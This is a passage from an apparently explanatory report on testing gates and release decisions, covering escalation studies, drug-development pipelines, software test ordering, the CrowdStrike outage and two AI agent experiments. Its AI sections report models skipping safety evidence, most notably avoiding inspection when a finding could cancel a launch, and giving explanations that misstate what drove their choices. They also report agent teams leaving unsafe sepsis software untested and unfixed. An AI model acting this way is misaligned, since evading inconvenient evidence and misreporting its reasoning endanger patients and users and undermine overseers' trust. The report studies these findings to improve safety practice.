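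Schmidt's participants became more willing to stop as bad news accumulated, but a real company may not. *Stage-Gate Escalation*, a study of the former handset maker Sony Ericsson, describes business cases that were hard to disprove early because so much was uncertain. Better information arrived later, but by then people were concentrating on finishing the project and reluctant to update the case. When they did revise it downwards, the project got extra attention from the organisation, which seemed to make cancellation less likely. Drug companies have also been reluctant to stop failing projects.

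A fixed stopping rule can fail too, particularly when a result only just breaches it. Liang (2021), in *The goal is attainable*, gave a version of the valve case to 128 MBA students. Some learned that the product needed a market share of at least 25%, and it then reached 23.75%. These students saw the results as less negative than students with no rule did, and were more likely to continue, even if they had no responsibility for the launch. The rule had become a target that seemed within reach. A developer with a numerical safety threshold could be similarly tempted to continue when a model narrowly fails it, so the rule should specify what happens after a narrow failure.

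These business cases were simpler than a release decision. Participants worked alone on a short written exercise (Schmidt's took about half an hour), and in the valve case they could work out which option was worth more. A company can't look up the expected harm from releasing a model. It also has options the participants lacked, such as adding safeguards or delaying the release. Those middle options could make it easier to respond to bad news, but they could also give managers a respectable way to continue despite it.

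### AI agents that decide whether to look

An AI agent that manages a series of tests may have to decide whether the next one is worth running. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) put four models in a similar position. Each model played a professional about to deploy a system in a field such as healthcare or fraud detection. It could inspect some safety evidence first or launch immediately. A successful launch earned 100 points, a failure after launch lost 150, and cancelling earned nothing.

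Tafveez ran each model five times on 900 scenarios, which varied the probability and severity of a problem, the cost of inspecting, and how the prompt presented the evidence. The table shows how often the models inspected. The last column comes from a separate set of 50 scenarios, chosen partly because the models' decisions in them were easy to sway, so its figures are not typical rates.

| Model | Overall | Negligible to high severity | 10% to 70% probability | Free to 60 points |
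|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96% | 85% to nearly 100% | nearly 100% throughout | 100% to 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 51% to 98% | 60% to 81% | 100% to 32% |
| GPT-5.5 | 68% | 39% to nearly 100% | 60% to 74% | 100% to 33% |
| o3 | 48% | 15% to 89% | 40% to 53% | 100% to 18% |

Severity and cost had large effects, but probability had a surprisingly small one. Suppose that any problem would ruin the launch and that inspecting always reveals it. Inspecting then saves 150 points whenever there is a problem, so it is worth 15 points at a probability of 10% and 105 points at 70%. An agent maximizing points would refuse to spend 30 points on inspecting in the first case but would spend 60 in the second. Inspecting saves fewer points when problems are less serious, which may explain some of the models' weak response to probability.

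The models nearly always justified their choices in terms of expected value, but these explanations did not reliably show what had influenced them. In scenarios where a model had skipped the evidence, Tafveez raised the probability of a problem to 70%. Sonnet 4.6 mentioned the change in more than 90% of its new explanations but reversed its decision in only 30% of cases. Presenting the evidence as a named report that the model could search for, instead of as scattered records, reversed between 48% and 80% of selected decisions, yet the models often didn't mention this change. A company that wants to know why an agent skipped a test should therefore vary the conditions and see whether the decision changes, as well as asking the agent.

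Tafveez also checked whether the models avoided evidence that would oblige them to fix a problem, and in general they did not. When inspection was free, o3 inspected only 40% of the time if a finding created a duty to act and might also delay or cancel the launch, but 86% of the time if the duty remained without the threat of cancellation. When inspection was expensive, mentioning a duty made GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 inspect more often, perhaps because it made the check sound like a required procedure. This is a reason to make a full evaluation a fixed step for an agent instead of an optional purchase.

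A major limitation of the experiment as a guide to real testing is that each model learned from the prompt that evidence existed and what it would cost. An agent running tests at a company might have to notice for itself that something was missing. The severity results also need careful interpretation, because the most serious problem involved bias against a protected group and legal exposure, so the kind of harm changed as well as its size.

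### AI agents working in teams

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams, using five Claude models. In one task, the agents built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but it was impossible to meet both targets. Either a single agent did the whole job, or a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents. The researchers ran most combinations of model and set-up about 30 times.

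Teams of agents built less safe software than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 points or less for the two other models. But the gap did not consistently grow with capability. In a second task, building a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points.

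Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software, to discover that it was missing patients, and to try to fix it once they knew. Averaged across the models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more cases than teams. After the researchers accounted for those three behaviours, the difference shrank to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant. This kind of analysis can't prove that the behaviours caused the gap, and in the news task the behaviours consistently explained the gap for only one model.

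The researchers had separate reviewers, fellow coders, or the manager approve each piece of work before it could go forward, much like a series of small gates. This did not reliably close the gap, even when the researchers told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a designated safety lead, an agent that was responsible for the finished system and could change any part of it. On the news task with Opus 4.6, even this left a gap of 8 points.

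A release process can have the same weakness if each team approves its own test and nobody is responsible for the model as a whole. The experiment can't show how often that happens among people, or whether models from other companies behave like Claude. It also used the single agent's choice as the standard for judging teams, although a single agent can also balance safety and cost badly.

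## Records from drug development

Drug companies run many candidates through steadily more expensive tests, and researchers have published figures on the results for decades. A drug that passes a cheap test must still pass the costly ones, so most of the process is a stop-on-failure sequence. Drug companies are looking for the rare good drug, whereas safety testers are looking for the rare dangerous model. The possible errors at a drug gate are therefore rejecting a good drug and advancing a bad one.

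### From the laboratory to the market

A candidate drug first goes through laboratory assays, which are quick tests on molecules and cells, and then animal studies. Phase I trials test its safety in a few dozen people, phase II trials look for signs that it works in a few hundred patients, and phase III trials measure its effect in larger groups. A regulator then reviews the evidence. Some companies run further studies, known as phase IV, after approval.

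The average costs in the table are in 2018 dollars and come from *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024). The last two columns are calculated from the paper's success rates.

| Stage | Months | Cost per candidate | Share that moves on | Candidates entering per approved drug | Cost per approved drug, with failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
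| Laboratory and animal tests | 31 | $11.8m | 68% | 11.8 | $139m |
| Phase I | 28 | $7.1m | 60% | 8.0 | $57m |
| Phase II | 34 | $21.0m | 36% | 4.8 | $101m |
| Phase III | 38 | $89.3m | 66% | 1.7 | $154m |

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves 88% of the drugs that reach it, and 8.5% of candidates get from the first stage to the market. An approved drug costs $173 million on average to develop, including review and later studies. Adding the cost of failures brings this to $516 million, and adding the return investors could have earned elsewhere brings it to $879 million.

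Phase III costs more than seven times as much per candidate as the laboratory and animal stage, but only about 11% more per approved drug, because nearly 12 candidates go through the early tests for each approval. A cheap screen can take up a large part of the budget if enough candidates go through it. (Sertkaya and colleagues did not measure the early costs directly, but estimated them with a ratio from an older study.)

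Better early screens have removed some causes of failure. According to Tsaioun, Bottlaender and Mabondzo (2009), in *ADDME*, problems with how the body absorbs and processes a drug caused 40% of clinical failures in 1993. After companies began testing for these problems in the laboratory, the share fell to 11%. The lead author worked for a firm that sells such tests, but the larger problem is that these figures are shares of failures, which would fall even if just as many drugs failed, but for other reasons.

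Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues (2026), in *Need for NAMs*, reviewed six decades of published figures and found that between 80% and 91% of drugs entering trials had failed, with the peak in the 2000s and 2010s. Some of these researchers campaign against animal testing, and one works for a company that sells an alternative, though the failure rates come from other people's studies. A flat or rising failure rate shows that removing one common cause of failure need not make the whole process more successful. It doesn't show that the screens were useless, because standards of proof and the diseases companies worked on also changed over the period.

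### Quick win, fast fail

By 2010, phase II trials, in the middle of the sequence, looked especially wasteful. *Phase II failures* reports that the phase II success rate at a group of 16 companies fell from 28% in 2006–2007 to 18% in 2008–2009. Steven Paul, then president of Eli Lilly's research laboratories, told an industry panel covered in Pink Sheet's *Pharma's R&D Fix* that companies could renew their stock of drugs every decade or so, but not by running research the way they were.

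Paul and colleagues proposed an alternative, "quick win, fast fail", in *How to improve R&D productivity* (2010). They estimated a cash cost of $873 million per new drug. *Changing R&D models in research-based pharmaceutical companies* reports that they attributed 63% of this to clinical development and 33% to everything before it. Under their proposal, a company would run a small, inexpensive human study early to test whether a drug works as intended. More candidates would then fail before the large trials, and the rest would be more likely to succeed. The company could spend the savings on finding new candidates.

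The figures from Sertkaya and colleagues allow a rough estimate of what this could save. Suppose a company adds a $5 million pilot study before phase II, and the pilot stops half of the drugs that would have failed in phase II or III. The pilots cost $24 million per approved drug and save $65 million in later trials, a net gain of $41 million. But if the pilot also stops one good drug in ten, the company must start with 11% more candidates for the same number of approvals, and the gain shrinks to about $9 million. A fast-fail strategy therefore depends on the early study being accurate as well as cheap.

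Moving a decisive test earlier also means moving less decisive ones later. McKinsey's *The road to positive R&D returns* gives the example of two-year cancer studies, which companies often begin before they know whether a drug works, to save time if it succeeds. If the drug fails, as it probably will, the money is wasted. Under the ratio rule, these studies belong near the end because they are slow and expensive and rarely stop a drug.

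Lilly tried the approach in a small, separate unit called Chorus, which takes drugs from selection to the first evidence that they work. *A decade of innovation in pharmaceutical R&D* reports substantial improvements in time and cost over the unit's first ten years. A separate unit also differs from the rest of the company in staff, incentives and perhaps the drugs it receives, so the order of tests may explain only part of the improvement.

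"Fail early" is still common practice. *What Do Oral Drugs Really Look Like?* (Brown, 2025) describes companies that rank projects by their chance of success and slow or stop the weaker ones. Brown points out that this depends on having predictive early tests, and that it is often hard to judge whether tests for a molecule's chemical faults are predictive, because a good chemist may be able to fix those faults.

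### Accuracy against volume

Between 1950 and 2010, research and development costs per new drug rose nearly a hundredfold after inflation, even though companies became able to test far more molecules at much lower cost. Scannell and Bosley built a mathematical model to explain how both could be true in *When Quality Beats Quantity* (2016).

The model starts with a pool of candidates, of which A would win approval if fully developed and U would not. Each gate keeps some share of the good candidates and some share of the bad ones. The ratio of good to bad among the survivors is

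(A ÷ U) × (share of good kept ÷ share of bad kept at gate 1) × (the same for gate 2) × …

If each of three gates passes 80% of the good drugs and 10% of the bad ones that reach it, the ratio of good drugs to bad ones increases 512-fold. A pool that starts with one good drug for every 1,000 bad ones ends with about one for every two. The three gates together also reject 49% of the good drugs.

Scannell and Bosley measure a screen's predictive validity by the correlation, across all candidates, between scores on the screen and scores on the final outcome, such as performance with the regulator. A correlation of 1 would mean that the screen ranks candidates perfectly, and 0 would mean that it does no better than chance.

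The company then sets a cut-off. If only the best candidate in 1,000 passes, the company must screen about 1,000 candidates for each one that goes forward. A stricter cut-off therefore requires more tests, and the model treats strictness and test volume as the same quantity. A second cut-off, on the final outcome, defines which candidates are good. The model uses the correlation and the two cut-offs to calculate what share of the candidates that pass are good.

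The table applies the model to a pool in which 1% of candidates are good. It compares a tenfold increase in volume with a rise of 0.1 in the correlation.

| | Correlation 0.3, best 1 in 1,000 passes | Correlation 0.5, best 1 in 100 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Share of passes that are good | 8% | 13% |
| With ten times the volume | 12% | 23% |
| With the correlation 0.1 higher | 14% | 19% |

With the weaker screen, the small gain in accuracy helps more than testing ten times as many molecules, but with the better screen and the looser cut-off, the extra volume helps more. Scannell and Bosley found that accuracy helped more across much of the range they examined, and that extra volume achieved almost nothing when the correlation was very low. They suspect that most people in drug discovery would dismiss a 0.1 difference in correlation as experimental noise but see a tenfold rise in volume as a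 major advance.

Several weak tests are a poor substitute for one good one. In another example, 100 of every 1,000 candidates are good, and each test passes the top tenth of the original pool. One test with a correlation of 0.9 finds about 71 of the good candidates, two tests with correlations of 0.7 find about 30, and three with correlations of 0.6 find about 14. A second test can lower the share of good drugs among the survivors if it mostly repeats the first test and predicts the final outcome poorly.

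The model assumes that scores follow bell curves, though other shapes often gave similar results. It also assumes that candidates stay the same from test to test, but Tsaioun and colleagues note that one bad laboratory result seldom ends a project and is more likely to lead chemists to change the molecule. The figures apply to early research, where at most one candidate in ten is good, and Scannell and Bosley say the numerical conclusions would differ for late trials.

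Their account of history is more speculative. They suggest that researchers stopped needing the most predictive laboratory and animal models once those models had led to successful treatments, which left the diseases for which the models are poor. This fits the long decline, but nobody has measured the average accuracy of these models over time.

It is hard to measure how well an early screen predicts success in patients, because only drugs that pass the earlier screens reach the final test. Companies usually judge an early screen by whether the drugs it selects do well at the next stage, which is only a stand-in for success in patients. A cell test might predict animal results very well even though neither predicts what happens in people. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* covered treatments for acute injuries that had reached human trials after rodent studies. Of 83 drug therapies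 with known outcomes, only three were new drugs that regulators approved for the use tested, and four more were successes with caveats.

An AI company has too few models to make up for a weak screen with volume, but the analysis's warning about stand-in measures still applies. A company that checks a cheap benchmark only against a more expensive one may learn little about whether either tracks real harm.

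### AstraZeneca changes its gates

AstraZeneca is the best-known case of a company that reviewed its own failures and then changed its criteria. Cook and colleagues studied its small-molecule projects from 2005 to 2010. *Computational Approaches in Preclinical Studies on Drug Discovery and Development* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) reports that safety and toxicity were the main reasons for closing projects. In the later clinical stages, projects more often failed because the drug did not work. Cook and colleagues also concluded that rewarding teams for the number of projects they advanced had sometimes done harm.

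The company adopted a framework with five headings: the right target, tissue, safety, patient and commercial potential. Teams had to show, for instance, that the biological target plays a part in the disease and that the drug reaches the relevant tissue. In a 2018 follow-up, company researchers reported that the success rate from choosing a candidate drug to the end of phase III had risen from 4% in 2005–2010 to 19% in 2012–2016.

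That is a large improvement, but it is hard to say how much of it came from the new gates. AstraZeneca also concentrated on fewer diseases and reorganised its research sites, and the framework changed five things at once. There was no comparison group, and a success rate as low as 4% would probably have recovered somewhat anyway. Clinical development up to the end of phase III takes about seven years, so the figure for 2012–2016 must combine drugs at different stages instead of following one group throughout. A stricter gate can also raise the success rate by rejecting more drugs, both good and bad.

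### Pricing a better screen

The Liver-Chip is a small device containing human liver cells, with channels that imitate blood flow. It is meant to detect drugs that will damage the liver. Tsaioun and colleagues cite a study of 150 compounds from 12 companies in which animal tests predicted only about half of the liver damage seen in people. The antibiotic trovafloxacin, which caused liver damage, became Pfizer's top seller after its launch in 1997 and may have cost the company $8.5 billion in lawsuits.

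Ewart, Apostolou and colleagues (2022), in *Performance assessment and economic analysis of a human Liver-Chip for predictive toxicology*, tested 870 chips on 27 drugs whose effects on people were already known, including trovafloxacin. The staff who dosed the chips and analysed the results did not know which drug was which. An industry consortium had set the standard the chips had to meet and had recommended drugs to test, which made it harder for the researchers to choose an easy test. The chips had a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 100%.

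Ewart and colleagues then estimated that routine use of the chip would be worth more than $3 billion a year to the industry. They reasoned that when a company catches a toxic drug in the laboratory, it can spend the money saved on trials to develop better drugs. By Sertkaya and colleagues' figures, a drug that fails at the end of phase II has cost about $28 million in trials, and one that fails at the end of phase III about $117 million. To save $3 billion directly, the industry would have to avoid roughly 107 of these phase II failures or 26 of these phase III failures every year. Only some failures involve the liver, so much of the estimate probably comes from the value of the additional drugs.

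The estimate also depends heavily on the chip's perfect specificity, because rejecting good drugs is expensive. Only five of the 27 drugs had one of the two mildest ratings for liver injury. A chip that wrongly flagged one harmless drug in five would still clear five harmless drugs in a row about a third of the time. Many of the researchers worked for Emulate, the company that makes the chip, so an independent test with more harmless drugs would be particularly useful.

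The developer of an AI screen could use the same method to estimate what a better screen would be worth in money, but would need to know what each error costs and how often the screen errs. The error rate is hard to measure because so few models are known to be dangerous.

### Firms that advance weak drugs

Some drug companies stop weak projects more readily than others. *Organizational Scope and Investment* (Guedj and Scharfstein, 2004) compares how large, established drug firms and small firms with no products on the market handled 235 cancer drugs that entered trials between 1990 and 2002. The small firms often had only one or two drugs in development, so stopping one could mean closing the company.

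| | Established firms | Small firms |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs in phase I | 139 | 96 |
| Moved to phase II within two years | 63 (45%) | 59 (61%) |
| Of those, moved to phase III within three years | 22 (35%) | 8 (14%) |
| Average share of patients whose tumours shrank in phase II | 12% | 6% |

Small firms with plenty of cash moved 76% of their drugs into phase II, and only one of those 31 drugs went on to phase III. Firms with little cash behaved more like established firms, perhaps because outside investors would not pay for a weak trial. This suggests that easy access to money weakened the gate.

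Guedj and Scharfstein found little evidence that small firms' drugs were worth more when they succeeded, which could have justified taking more risks. The small firms' drugs were about as novel as the others, and the few that reached the market sold less. The study can't rule out that small firms had worse drugs to choose from, but in that case they should have stopped more of them after phase I.

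Delay can also weaken a gate. *Excess Commitment in R&D* (Guenzel and Liu, 2024) compared the planned and actual end dates of each phase in more than 10,000 clinical trial projects. On average, firms ended 31% of projects at the next decision. That figure was about 4 percentage points lower when the delay in the previous phase was one standard deviation longer. The delays had no apparent connection with the quality of the drug, and the result held when the analysis included only delays caused by crowded trial sites.

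The effect was twice as strong when the same chief executive had been in charge throughout the phase, which fits the laboratory studies of commitment. This is some evidence, from real decisions with a lot of money at stake, that a slow and expensive early stage makes a company less willing to stop later. Running cheap tests first may help because the company then decides whether to stop when it has invested less. Guenzel and Liu did not find a significant increase in harmful side effects from the extra drugs that reached the market, perhaps because those drugs still had to pass the later gates.

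### Good drugs that nobody counts

Drug companies can count the bad drugs that pass an early gate, because these usually fail later and the companies record the loss. A good drug that the gate rejects never reaches patients, so nobody learns that it would have worked. Companies therefore have an incentive to make their gates stricter, which reduces the only error they can count.

Scannell and Bosley's model shows how misleading the visible results can be. In one case, 10% of candidates are good, and the company runs four tests in a row, each with a correlation of only 0.3. Of the drugs that survive, 48% are good, which looks like a success. But the company screens about 739 candidates for each good drug it finds, so it rejects nearly 99% of the good ones.

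Some approved drugs do poorly on early checks, which suggests that companies may be discarding others that would work. A popular check called the Rule of 5 uses simple features, such as a molecule's weight, to predict whether it will work as a pill. Brown reports that 83% of oral drugs approved between 2010 and 2019 broke at most one part of the rule, so 17% broke more than one. The body absorbs only about 1% of an oral dose of xanomeline, which would look disqualifying in an early screen, yet the FDA approved it as part of a combination. These are only the drugs that somebody kept working on, so they don't show how many similar ones companies abandoned.

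In a clear-on-pass sequence for AI models, the uncounted errors are the misses, which may come to light only when they do harm.

### Costly tests after approval

Drug regulators sometimes approve a drug on a quick result and leave the slower test for later. The FDA created accelerated approval in 1992, when people with HIV were dying while they waited for treatments. For drugs that treat serious conditions, it lets the agency rely on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. In cancer, this is often tumour shrinkage, which doctors can see long before they know whether patients live longer. The company can sell the drug straight away but usually has to run a confirmatory trial to show that it helps patients. If the trial fails, the FDA can withdraw the approval.

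Many of these confirmatory trials have been late. In 2022, the inspector general of the US health department counted 278 accelerated approvals since the programme began. Companies had not completed the trials for 104 of them, and the trials for 35 of those 104 were past their planned completion dates. Once a drug is on sale, its maker has less reason to hurry a trial that could end those sales. Patients may also be unwilling to join a trial where they might not get a drug their doctor could prescribe.

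Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024) studied 46 cancer drug uses that received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. After more than five years, confirmatory trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for 20 of them (43%). The FDA had given regular approval to 63%, because it sometimes accepted further evidence from surrogate measures. The uses without a demonstrated benefit had not all failed, since some trials were unfinished and others had not measured survival well.

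Withdrawing a drug can be slow even after it clearly fails a trial. The FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in 2011. Its confirmatory trial found no benefit in 2019, but the drug stayed on the market until 2023 while the manufacturer contested its removal.

Under a law Congress passed in December 2022, the FDA can require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves a drug, and companies must report on the trial's progress about every six months. The law also created a faster procedure for withdrawing approval and made it an offence to neglect a required trial. These changes deal with late trials and slow withdrawals, but they don't make surrogate endpoints better at predicting whether patients will benefit.

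There is still a strong case for early access. FDA staff reported in 2011 that, for cancer drugs that later received regular approval, the median gap between accelerated and regular approval was 3.9 years. Someone with a fatal illness and no other treatment can die in that time without getting an effective drug. Imatinib, a leukaemia drug that received accelerated approval in 2001, extended many patients' lives by years. If the FDA had waited for final proof, the deaths during the delay would have been as hard to count as the good drugs that companies reject.

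The argument is strongest when the people who take the risk also stand to benefit, and when a doctor can stop the treatment if it goes wrong. An AI developer that releases a model before finishing an uplift study puts people who never chose to use the model at risk.

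## Studies of software testing and release

Software companies also release products before they have tested everything, but they can often withdraw a faulty version within hours. Because they release so often and record so many test results, researchers have far more data on test order in software than in drug development. Most software faults also do less harm than a bad drug, so companies have been freer to experiment with skipping tests.

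### From a programmer's change to the public

A release pipeline is the series of checks a code change goes through before it reaches users. It usually begins with unit tests, which check small pieces of code quickly. Integration tests take longer because they check whether several parts work together. After a colleague has reviewed the change, the company releases the new version to a small share of users and monitors it. If something goes wrong, engineers roll it back, returning everyone to the previous version.

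*Speculative Testing at Google with Transition Prediction* (Kondareddy, Azad and colleagues, 2025) describes how programmers at Google test a change on their own machines and then send it for review, which also starts a limited set of automated tests. Google runs the comprehensive tests only after the change has joined the shared code, because running them on every change would take too much computing power. A broken test therefore takes an hour or two to show up, and it can take four hours or more for the programmer to be notified or the system to reverse the change. Because tests sometimes fail when nothing is wrong with the change, the system automatically reverses only changes that break at least ten build or test targets.

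Google's *Canarying Releases* explains that some faults get past all the tests because test environments differ from real use and tests don't cover every situation. Google therefore runs a new version on a small part of the service, called the canary, and compares it with the rest. If a faulty version fails 20% of requests but handles only 5% of traffic, the overall error rate is 1%. The canary has to run long enough and receive enough varied traffic to be representative. At a quiet hour, it may miss a fault that appears only under heavy load. Engineers also have to choose what to measure and how much change to tolerate. If the limits are too strict, false alarms can lead staff to ignore the canary or turn it off.

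### Scoring an order of tests

Regression tests check that a change hasn't broken something that used to work. Large projects have thousands of them, and testers may have to stop before they finish, so it helps to run the most useful tests first. Researchers usually score an order by its average percentage of faults detected, or APFD. *Empirically Evaluating the Use of Bytecode for Diversity-Based Test Case Prioritisation* (2025) gives the formula:

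APFD = 1 − (TF₁ + TF₂ + … + TFₘ) ÷ (n × m) + 1 ÷ (2n)

Here n is the number of tests, m is the number of faults, and TF₁ is the position of the first test that detects fault 1. Suppose there are five tests and two faults, each detected by a different test. If those two tests run first and second, the score is 1 − 3/10 + 1/10, or 0.8. If they run fourth and fifth, it is 0.2. A random order scores 0.5 on average.

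APFD depends on the tests' positions in the order, not on how long they take to run. If one of the two useful tests takes a minute and the other takes an hour, the score is 0.8 whichever goes first, although running the short one first finds the first fault 59 minutes sooner. The ratio rule would put the short test first. *A Slice-Based Change Impact Analysis for Regression Test Case Prioritization* (2025) warns that preferring a higher APFD regardless of cost is an oversimplification. The basic formula also gives every fault the same weight, which would be a serious flaw in a score for safety tests.

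*Predictive Test Optimization Without Historical Failure Data* (Jungwirth, Nömmer and colleagues, 2026) used APFD to compare ways of ordering tests on three large projects: BMW's self-driving software, the code-analysis product Teamscale, and the software development platform GitLab.

| How the order was chosen | BMW | Teamscale | GitLab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on past test failures | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
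| Model trained on which tests and code changed together | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Tests whose wording most resembles the changed code | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Recently failed tests first | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Random | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

The model in the second row needs no record of failures. It learns from thousands of cases where programmers edited some code and a test in the same change, which probably means the two are related. It did relatively well when there was little failure history. This is common, since 39% of the failing tests in the study had no recorded earlier failure. Failure records can also be misleading, because many tests are "flaky" and give different results on the same code. In JabRef, an open-source reference manager, over 90% of 1,065 failures were flaky.

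AI developers also have few recorded failures, so a method that doesn't need failure records is appealing. But they probably have no comparable record of which test goes with which change, because further training can alter a model's behaviour in unplanned ways. The method also did badly on two BMW changes where the failing test covered a large part of the code and had not changed during the study. Safety evaluations are usually broad tests of this kind.

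### Running only the tests most likely to fail

A company can also skip the tests least likely to fail. According to undated slides from Google, 96% of changes there did not alter any test result. For the other 4%, a perfect predictor could have skipped more than 98% of the selected tests without missing a changed result.

Facebook's *Predictive test selection* describes a system that selects tests by learning from past code changes and test results. The paper reports that, after more than a year in use, the system was catching over 99.9% of faulty changes before other engineers could see them, while running a third of the tests that depended on the modified code. It can do this while missing up to 5% of individual test failures, because one faulty change often makes several tests fail.

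To find faults sooner, Google predicts about every 20 minutes which tests are most likely to have started failing, and runs those. Kondareddy and colleagues evaluated this method on three months of records containing about 20,000 distinct breakages. Running 25% of the test targets found 85% of breakages, and the median time to detect a newly broken target fell from 107 minutes to 37.

Google's 85% and Facebook's 99.9% are not directly comparable. Facebook's system checks changes before they join the shared code, whereas Google's looks for faults that an earlier round of tests missed, which are probably harder to find.

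The 15% that Google's fast runs miss are also less of a problem than they seem, because the comprehensive tests still run afterwards, so a wrong prediction only loses some time. An AI developer could copy this arrangement by running a quick screen on every snapshot and the full evaluation only on the release candidate. Facebook's arrangement would be much harder to copy because it depends on a large record of past faults to show that the skipped tests were safe to skip.

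### Do late faults cost more to fix?

Programmers often justify early testing by saying that a fault becomes far more expensive to fix the longer it stays in the system. *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) traced this claim to the software engineer Barry Boehm, who reported it in 1976 and again in a 1981 book. Boehm's data came from large projects at companies such as IBM and Bell Labs, and showed costs rising about a hundredfold before the software reached customers. Costs rose less steeply for small projects.

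Menzies and colleagues traced nearly every later citation they found to Boehm's book or related work. One published table listed nine sources for the claim, but only Boehm's used real project data, and several of the others were invented examples. Even so, the professional programmers they surveyed agreed more strongly with one version of the claim than with any of ten other "laws" of software engineering.

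They then examined 171 projects from 2006 to 2014, whose developers had logged their working time in minutes. The table shows the median time to fix a fault, by when it entered the project and when it was removed.

| Fault introduced during | Fixed at the first review | Fixed in integration testing | Fixed in system testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 13 minutes | 33 minutes | 24 minutes |
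| Design | 11 minutes | 17 minutes | 13 minutes |
| Coding | 10 minutes | 14 minutes | 13 minutes |

None of these increases was statistically significant. The study's only significant increase was for faults introduced during planning, which took 24 minutes to fix in unit testing compared with 8 at the first review. Menzies and colleagues suggest that modern tools and working methods may have made late changes easier than they were in the era of punched cards.

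The data rule out a hundredfold rise in fix times in these projects, but not a moderate one. Faults in the requirements took roughly twice as long to fix in the later tests, and the times varied so much that the analysis could easily have missed a real difference of that size. The projects were also small, with a median length of 61 days and a median team of six. All of them followed a method designed to remove faults early, developed by the employer of two of the researchers. The records stop before delivery, and the claim may be strongest for faults fixed after that point. Participants from Toshiba and IBM at an earlier series of workshops said faults in large projects cost more than 100 times as much to fix after delivery, though they did not publish their data.

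An AI developer therefore shouldn't justify an early screen with Boehm's curve. Neither dataset covers trained models, in which engineers can't correct a fault by editing a line of code. Both also measure what developers spend on repairs but not the harm a fault does to users in the meantime, which is the main reason to find a dangerous model early.

### Approval boards

Some companies require a change approval board, a group outside the programming team, to approve changes before release, much like committee sign-off at an AI company. *Streamlining change approval*, from DORA, a research programme that surveys people who work in software, says that such boards worsen performance. DORA found no evidence that firms with formal outside review had fewer failed changes. It recommends review by colleagues during development, backed by automated tests.

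Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* says that organisations with formal external approval were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers. A passage quoted by Vinta Software calls external approval "worse than having no change approval process at all". According to that passage, external approval was correlated with slower delivery and slower recovery from failures, but not with the share of changes that failed.

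A survey like this can't show that the boards caused the poor results. DORA says that organisations often add heavier approvals after they have had stability problems, so poor performance may lead to boards instead of the other way round. Banks and other firms with old, tightly regulated systems may also be more likely both to have a board and to be slow. And because the performance measures include speed, any approval step that adds waiting time lowers a firm's score, even if it prevents serious failures.

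The lack of a correlation between boards and failed changes is also hard to interpret. Suppose 10% of changes fail at ordinary firms, and firms with fragile systems would see 20% fail without a board and 10% with one. If only the fragile firms have boards, a survey would show no difference in failure rates, even though the boards prevented half of the failures at those firms.

Forrester's *The New Change Management* reports a survey with nearly the opposite result: effective change management correlated strongly with better availability. This is weak evidence for boards, because firms are likely to call their process effective when their systems stay up. Forrester and DORA both say that companies waste effort by sending low-risk changes through the same heavy process as risky ones.

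Boards may also rarely reject changes. The reference site sysdesign-wiki quotes a review by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority in which boards approved over 90% of the major changes they saw, and some rejected none in 2019. According to the site, a board with a 100% approval rate does not filter out risk. That is slightly overstated, since programmers may prepare more carefully when they know a board will review their work. But outsiders have little reason to trust the approval of a board that never rejects anything.

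DORA's most plausible explanation for the harm is that slow approval leads companies to release changes in large batches, which are more likely to go wrong. AI developers can't do much about this, because a new frontier model is one very large batch of changes.

### The CrowdStrike failure

According to The Hacker News (2024), a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows devices in July 2024. The company's sensor, a program that watches for attacks, runs deep inside Windows and starts early when the computer boots. New versions of the sensor go through long testing, but CrowdStrike also updates it with small files describing new kinds of attack, which go out much faster. The company regards these files as configuration data, not code.

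CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch introduced that February. The definition for a new type of file listed 21 inputs, but the sensor supplied only 20. Nobody noticed because every test file had a wildcard in the 21st position, so the sensor never needed to look at that input. The 12 automated test cases and a stress test passed, and the first four files released to customers worked.

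On July 19, CrowdStrike released two more files, one of which required the 21st input. An automated check called the Content Validator passed that file because the validator was also built for a sensor that supplied 21 inputs. When the sensor tried to read the missing input, the computer crashed.

CrowdStrike did not use two later checks that could have caught the fault: running each new file in the part of the sensor that would interpret it, and releasing the files in stages. According to its *Falcon Content Update Preliminary Post Incident Report*, the company relied on the earlier stress test, its trust in the validator and the success of previous files. In effect, this was a clear-on-pass sequence, in which a new file skipped a realistic test because it had passed a quick check and earlier results were good.

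A staged rollout would probably have worked very well, because the fault was severe and appeared almost at once. By July 29, ten days after the release, about 99% of the sensors were back online. CrowdStrike has since added staged deployment, tests of every new file, and a check that the number of inputs matches. It also hired two outside firms to review its code and processes. This account of the causes comes from the company itself.

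The validator and the product it was checking both failed because they relied on the definition with 21 inputs. AI developers run a similar risk when one team's assumptions about how a model could be dangerous shape both the safeguards and the tests. They should also be careful about which updates they call minor, since CrowdStrike's file was small but could crash the whole machine.

### Review when AI agents write the code

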